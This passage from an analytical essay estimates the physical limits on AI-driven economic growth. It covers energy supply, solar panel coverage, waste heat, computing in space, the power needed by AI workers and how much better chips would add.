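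The two came closer to agreeing than their opening positions suggest. The commenter accepted that declining growth rates were significant evidence for Vinding's view, though the end of rapid population growth might explain them. The commenter also said that more hardware alone would raise some growth rates, but that an explosion would come from the innovations behind better software. This treats an explosion as accelerating growth. If it instead means growth of 30% a year, the commenter conceded more than necessary, because the fixed-technology models show that quantity alone could produce that rate.

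Another commenter objected that electric motors were a selective example. When it is 10°C colder outside than inside, a perfect heat pump would deliver about 30 units of heat for each unit of electricity, while real ones deliver about four. Crops turn only about 0.1% of sunlight into food, and machines that crush rock use about 1% of their energy to break it. Vinding replied that he had not meant motors to represent all technology. For growth by copying, it matters more that a limit on each machine's efficiency does not limit the number of machines. People can install many more solar panels, even though each panel can capture no more than the light that falls on it.

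### How much energy can the Earth supply?

Forethought estimated how far the number of chips could grow by asking how much energy there is to run them. In March 2025 it put AI's share of the world's electricity at 0.1–0.3%, and thought this could rise about a hundredfold, to 10–30%. Solar power on Earth could raise the economy's total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Multiplying the two gives

100 × 3,000 = 300,000

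which is about 18 doublings of AI computing with chips that never improve. Only the 3,000 applies to the economy as a whole, and that is between 11 and 12 doublings. Forethought calls the work a rough research note and sets aside human obstacles such as regulation.

The hundredfold rise in AI's share already looks too large. The world generates about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average, and the AI chips in use at the end of 2025 could draw about 18–24 gigawatts, or 0.5–0.7% of it. Reaching 10–30% would multiply that share by about 17 to 50. Either AI's share grew quickly after the estimate or the estimate was too low. Either way, AI's share could double four to six more times, compared with nearly seven in the original figure.

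The 3,000-fold increase in energy is close to a physical maximum. The world now uses about 19 terawatts of energy in all forms, so 3,000 times as much would be 57,000 terawatts. About 94,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth's surface. Capturing 57,000 terawatts would mean covering the whole planet, including the oceans, with panels that are 60% efficient, well above the 40% or so that Vinding gives for the best panels.

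A square metre of land receives about 185 watts of sunlight on average over day and night, and an ordinary solar panel that is 22% efficient turns this into about 40 watts. Covering all 149 million square kilometres of land with these panels would yield about 6,000 terawatts. That is roughly 300 times the energy the world uses now, or a little over eight doublings, but it would leave no room for farms, forests or cities. Covering a tenth of the land would supply about 30 times today's energy, or about five doublings. Electricity also does more useful work than the same amount of energy in fuel, because motors and heat pumps waste less than engines and boilers, so the economy could grow somewhat further than these figures suggest.

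| Increase in energy use | What it would take | Years at 3% growth | Years at 30% growth | Years if output doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 times | Ordinary panels on a tenth of the land | 115 | 13 | 5 |
| 300 times | Ordinary panels on all land | 193 | 22 | 8 |
| 3,000 times | Panels with 60% efficiency over land and sea | 271 | 31 | 12 |

The table assumes that energy use grows in step with output. At today's growth rate, these limits are a century or more away. An exploding economy would reach them within a few decades, but it would be enormous by then. Even the limit in the first row allows growth of 30% a year for 13 years, if the economy can build panels fast enough.

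Growth models usually make land look less restrictive than this. Erdil and Besiroglu's basic formula leaves land out. If land were included with an exponent of 0.05, with constant returns to all inputs together, growth would still be at two-thirds of its original rate after a 3,000-fold expansion. But such a formula assumes that more machines can always make up for a shortage of land. No number of machines can collect more sunlight than arrives, so the formula becomes unreliable well before an economy has grown 3,000-fold.

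### Waste heat

Nuclear fission or fusion could supply energy without using much land, but nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. People now use energy at a rate of about 19 terawatts, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Using a hundred times as much would release 3.7 watts per square metre, about the same as the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Climate scientists expect a doubling to raise temperatures by around 3°C in the long run.

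At 3,000 times today's energy use, waste heat would be about 110 watts per square metre, nearly half as much as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. The planet would have to warm by about 26°C to radiate the extra heat away, not counting the effects of melting ice or additional water vapour. A nuclear-powered economy would therefore have to stop expanding on Earth after about seven doublings, or less than 18 years at 30% growth.

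Solar panels avoid most of this problem because the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. But they absorb more of it than most ground. If panels covered all land and absorbed an extra 15% of the incoming light, they would add about 8 watts per square metre averaged over the planet, which is twice the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. Covering a tenth of the land would add less than 1 watt per square metre, which is noticeable but much easier to offset.

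The physicist Tom Murphy, from whom Vinding takes the figure for motors, argues from waste heat that economic growth must end. Energy use cannot grow forever, because the planet has to radiate away the heat. Efficiency gains can get only so much more out of a fixed supply, because many devices are already close to their limits. If the economy kept growing anyway, energy would have to become an ever smaller share of it, until one person could afford to buy the world's whole supply. Murphy finds that absurd, since nothing works without energy.

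This is a good argument that physical growth on Earth cannot go on forever, but a much weaker one against an explosion that lasts one or two decades. Although a hundredfold increase in energy use is a tight limit over the next thousand years, it would still allow output to grow more in 18 years than it has since the start of the Industrial Revolution.

### More chips in space

The quantity of hardware could grow much further in space. The Sun emits about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and Forethought estimates that collecting it all would increase the energy supply a further billionfold, or 30 more doublings. Computers in space also would not warm the Earth, as long as the energy they used stayed there.

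Early expansion would be physically simple but demanding. Above the atmosphere, a 22% efficient solar panel that always faces the Sun produces about 300 watts per square metre, so a gigawatt of computing needs 3.3 square kilometres of panels. The chips also need radiators, because there is no air or water to carry heat away. Shedding a gigawatt takes a little more than a square kilometre of radiator, if it is at room temperature, shaded from the Sun and emits from both sides.

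The full billionfold increase would require surrounding the Sun with collectors. At the Earth's distance, these would have nearly four times the mass of the Moon even if they weighed only 1 kilogram per square metre. No plausible number of rockets could carry that much material from Earth, so machines would have to mine it and build the collectors in space. Binder's input-output tables cover none of the industries this would need. The estimate shows that limits on energy would not stop the number of chips from growing for a very long time, but it gives no reason to think that the number could keep doubling every year or two once the economy ran out of room on Earth.

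### How much power would AI workers use?

Whether chip efficiency matters on the way to these limits depends on how much computation an AI worker needs. At 10¹³ FLOP per joule, Forethought's round figure for today's chips, a worker that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s draws 100 watts:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s ÷ 10¹³ FLOP per joule = 100 joules a second

Eight billion such workers, one for every person alive, would draw 0.8 terawatts, less than a quarter of the electricity the world now generates. Because AI workers don't sleep, they would work as many hours as 35 billion full-time human workers. If each AI worker needed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the same workforce would draw 80 terawatts, about four times the world's total energy use.

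But an AI worker needs energy for more than its chips. The world uses about 2,400 watts per person across all uses, including heating, transport and factories. As a rough guide, suppose the robots, mines and factories behind each AI worker also use 2,400 watts. The last column of the table shows how many more workers the same energy could support if chips became 200 times as efficient, which is Ho and colleagues' central estimate for conventional silicon.

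| Computation per AI worker | Chip power per worker | Chip power for 8 billion workers | Chips' share of all energy used | Increase in workers from chips 200 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 100 watts | 0.8 terawatts | 4% | 1.04 times |
| 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 1 kilowatt | 8 terawatts | 29% | 1.4 times |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10 kilowatts | 80 terawatts | 81% | 5 times |

In the first row, the commenter is right that chip limits don't matter much. Almost all the energy goes to physical equipment, so even chips that used no power would free only 4% of the total. In the last row, computing uses most of the energy, and better chips would allow more than two extra doublings of the workforce. The disagreement over efficiency is therefore partly about how much computation it takes to do a person's work, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

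The figure of 10¹³ FLOP per joule is also optimistic for today's hardware, because it assumes low-precision arithmetic at full speed and leaves out cooling and networks. Counting all its equipment, Colossus achieves 6.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule in 16-bit arithmetic. At that rate, a worker in the first row would need 1.5 kilowatts, and eight billion would need 12 terawatts, more than three times the electricity the world generates. Eight-bit arithmetic would roughly halve the power needed. At these efficiencies, chips would use between a quarter and two-fifths of the energy instead of 4%. Efficiency gains would therefore matter, but they would add well under one doubling to the workforce.

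The equipment figure could be too high or too low. If AI workers mostly wrote software or did research, they would need little besides chips, and chip efficiency would limit their number almost directly. Workers that built power plants and mined copper might need far more than 2,400 watts each.

### What would better chips add?

Computation per joule is rarely the first obstacle. A worker that needed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would cost about $650,000 at the prices that Erdil and Besiroglu's trend implies for 2026. In their model, an economy whose workers cost $150,000 each already has to reinvest everything to grow by 30% a year. At more than four times that cost, workers would be too expensive for the economy to take off, long before it ran short of energy. It would need greater efficiency, but this could come from software instead of chips. Cutting the cost to $15,000 through hardware would require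 computation per dollar to rise about 43-fold, which would take 13 or 14 years if prices kept halving every 2.5 years. If software efficiency tripled every year, the same reduction would take about three and a half years.

Once AI labour is cheap enough, better chips mainly increase how much computing a limited supply of energy can support:

| Change | Increase in AI computing | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
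| AI takes 10–30% of electricity instead of 0.5–0.7% | 17–50 times | 4–6 |
| Ordinary solar panels cover all land | 300 times | 8 |
| Chips reach the limit of conventional silicon | 200 times | 7.6 |
| Chips reach Landauer's limit instead | 3 million times | 21–22 |

The first three changes together would give AI about 20 doublings of computing on Earth, more than a third of them from better chips. Better chips would therefore add a lot to what AI could think about, design or simulate, but much less to the output of goods. If AI uses 30% of all energy, even perfectly efficient chips would free only that 30%, enough for the rest of the economy to grow by a factor of 1.4, or half a doubling.

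Better chips, software, robots or factories could also help growth accelerate. Suppose, for example, that the number of chips grows at the continuous rate of 0.4 a year that Binder's figures imply for an electric economy, or 49% annually, and that each chip becomes 40% more efficient every year. Total computing would then grow by 109% a year. After about 16 years, chips would be 200 times as efficient and might stop improving. If they did, growth in computing would drop to 49% a year, a sharp slowdown but still explosive by any usual standard.

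In this example, the economy would also have grown 300-fold after a little more than 14 years, so it would run out of land for panels at about the time its chips reached their limit. If AI sped up chip research, the chips would reach their limit sooner, and their number could keep growing for several years after their quality stopped improving.
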